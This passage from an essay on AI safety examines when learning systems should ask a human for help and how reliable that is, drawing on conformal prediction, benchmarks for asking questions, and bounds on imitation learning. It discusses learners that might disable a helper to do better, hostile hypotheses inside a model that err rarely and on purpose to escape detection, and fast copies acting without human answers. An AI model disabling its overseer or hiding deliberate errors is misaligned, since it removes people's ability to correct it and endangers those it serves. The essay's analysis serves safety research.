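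In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot imagines the results of several possible actions, and a vision-language model estimates which result fits the robot's instructions. The researchers use labelled examples to measure how little probability the model sometimes gives to a correct choice, then set a threshold from this. The robot keeps every option above the threshold. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the robot keeps the correct option in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over.

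The guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the robot later meets. If engineers calibrated the plant's program on 200 ordinary nights, the guarantee wouldn't cover a night unlike all of them. Even on ordinary nights, it would allow an error in one case out of 20, and one of those errors could involve the relief valve.

Language-model agents can also learn to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) leaves three to five gaps in the information for each programming or database task, which an agent discovers only as it works. Agents lose points for needless questions as well as missed ones, and training on this score improved both their questions and their success at the tasks. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model learned to consult a larger one more often on harder problems. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*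 (2025) describes how easily such training goes wrong. If the reward for asking is too high, the agent uses up its budget of requests early, and if it is too low, the agent doesn't ask at all.

None of these experiments tests what happens when a learner can disable its helper, but in some the helper is absent for part of the time. In *SynAct* (2026), the expert is available only during training. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), agents train without the expert and later have to decide when to hand over control.

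The closest case is *EAPO* (2025), which gradually withholds an expert's answers during training. At training step s, each answer reaches the agent with probability 1/s, so by step 100 the agent receives only about one answer in 100. The agent learns to continue without the missing answers, but it can't learn that its own actions could cause them to stop, because the withholding depends only on the training step. The training also rewards success without the expert, so it gives the agent no reason to keep an expert available.

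Researchers could run a simple test in a simulated plant by adding a switch that cuts off the helper and making some tasks go slightly better without the helper. They could then record how often the learner uses the switch and whether it asks first. The helper would be another program, so nobody would be at risk.

### When no hypothesis is quite right

A neural network's predictions will never match a person exactly, so we also need to know what happens when the hypotheses include a close approximation of the true policy but not the true policy itself. Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case. But their proof that the true policy stays in the top set uses an argument about a gambler, which we can extend.

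Suppose one hypothesis never gives any of the technician's choices less than 99% of its true probability. The reciprocal of its weight can now rise on average, but by no more than about 1% per query. After n queries, the chance that it has ever left the top set is therefore at most

(α/w) × (1/0.99)ⁿ

With w = 0.1 and α = one in a million, this limit reaches 10% after about 916 queries and becomes useless after about 1,150. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 690 queries. So a near miss protects the technician only temporarily, though the protection lasts longer the closer the miss is.

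Even while the approximation stays in the top set, it has to be very accurate about the valve. The program opens the valve by itself with at most the probability that the approximation gives to that action. A typical network gives every action a positive probability. If the probability of opening the valve is one in a million per alarm, the risk over 10,000 alarms is at most 1%, whereas under the true policy it would be zero.

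Kosoy hopes to handle missing hypotheses with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The learner judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. For example, a hypothesis could put the probability that the technician shuts down the compressor on an alarm between 0.9 and 1, and leave open what she does when new equipment arrives. It can be true even if nobody can compute her exact policy. Kosoy describes such hypotheses as models of only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle.

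In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she said she had some idea of how this would work for imitation, but she didn't state a theorem. Christiano was fairly unsure it would work. The example shows one difficulty. If the imitator took the lowest probability in the set, it would shut down the compressor by itself nine times in ten and ring the bell otherwise. More answers from the technician wouldn't change this unless the imitator also had a narrower hypothesis that those answers didn't rule out.

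### The case for faithful imitation

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that imitation is nevertheless the easiest route to an AI that shares someone's values. Such an AI has to represent the person in enough detail to understand what she wants, and it has to care about those wants reliably, which he considers surprisingly hard. An imitator needs only the detailed representation, because a faithful model of a person already contains her values, and running it produces the actions she would take to pursue them. He argues that any other solution also has to build a model of her.

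Wyeth says the model has to keep acting like the person in new circumstances, over a long time and while it continues to learn. Engineers also have to prevent hostile planners from forming inside it, which he thinks is mainly a matter of making it generalise properly, and then find a safe way for it to improve itself. He expects hard engineering and theoretical problems, and a little philosophy, but nothing as difficult as solving all of decision theory. He also believes that a carefully built imitator would lose its competence at least as soon as its good values, so people could notice failures and correct them.

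The theorem about KL penalties supports part of this case. A Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that the teacher would never show, but it rarely behaves that way on its own. Reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more likely because it searches for whatever earns the most reward. A program that only imitates the technician avoids this problem but gives up most of the improvement that reinforcement learning could bring.

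Wyeth's hope that failures can be corrected is weaker in the plant, because the first failure there can kill the person who would notice it. The competent hostile hypotheses that Christiano described also err very rarely and on purpose, so watching for a loss of skill wouldn't reveal them.

Speed causes another problem. Wyeth sees it as an advantage that engineers could run a faithful model of a person faster as computers improve, which would give them a trustworthy researcher who works faster than any human. But if a copy of the technician works 100 times as fast as she does and asks her about 1% of its decisions, it asks her to make as many decisions each working day as she has time for. At 1,000 times her speed, it would have to wait for her most of the time or act without her answers.
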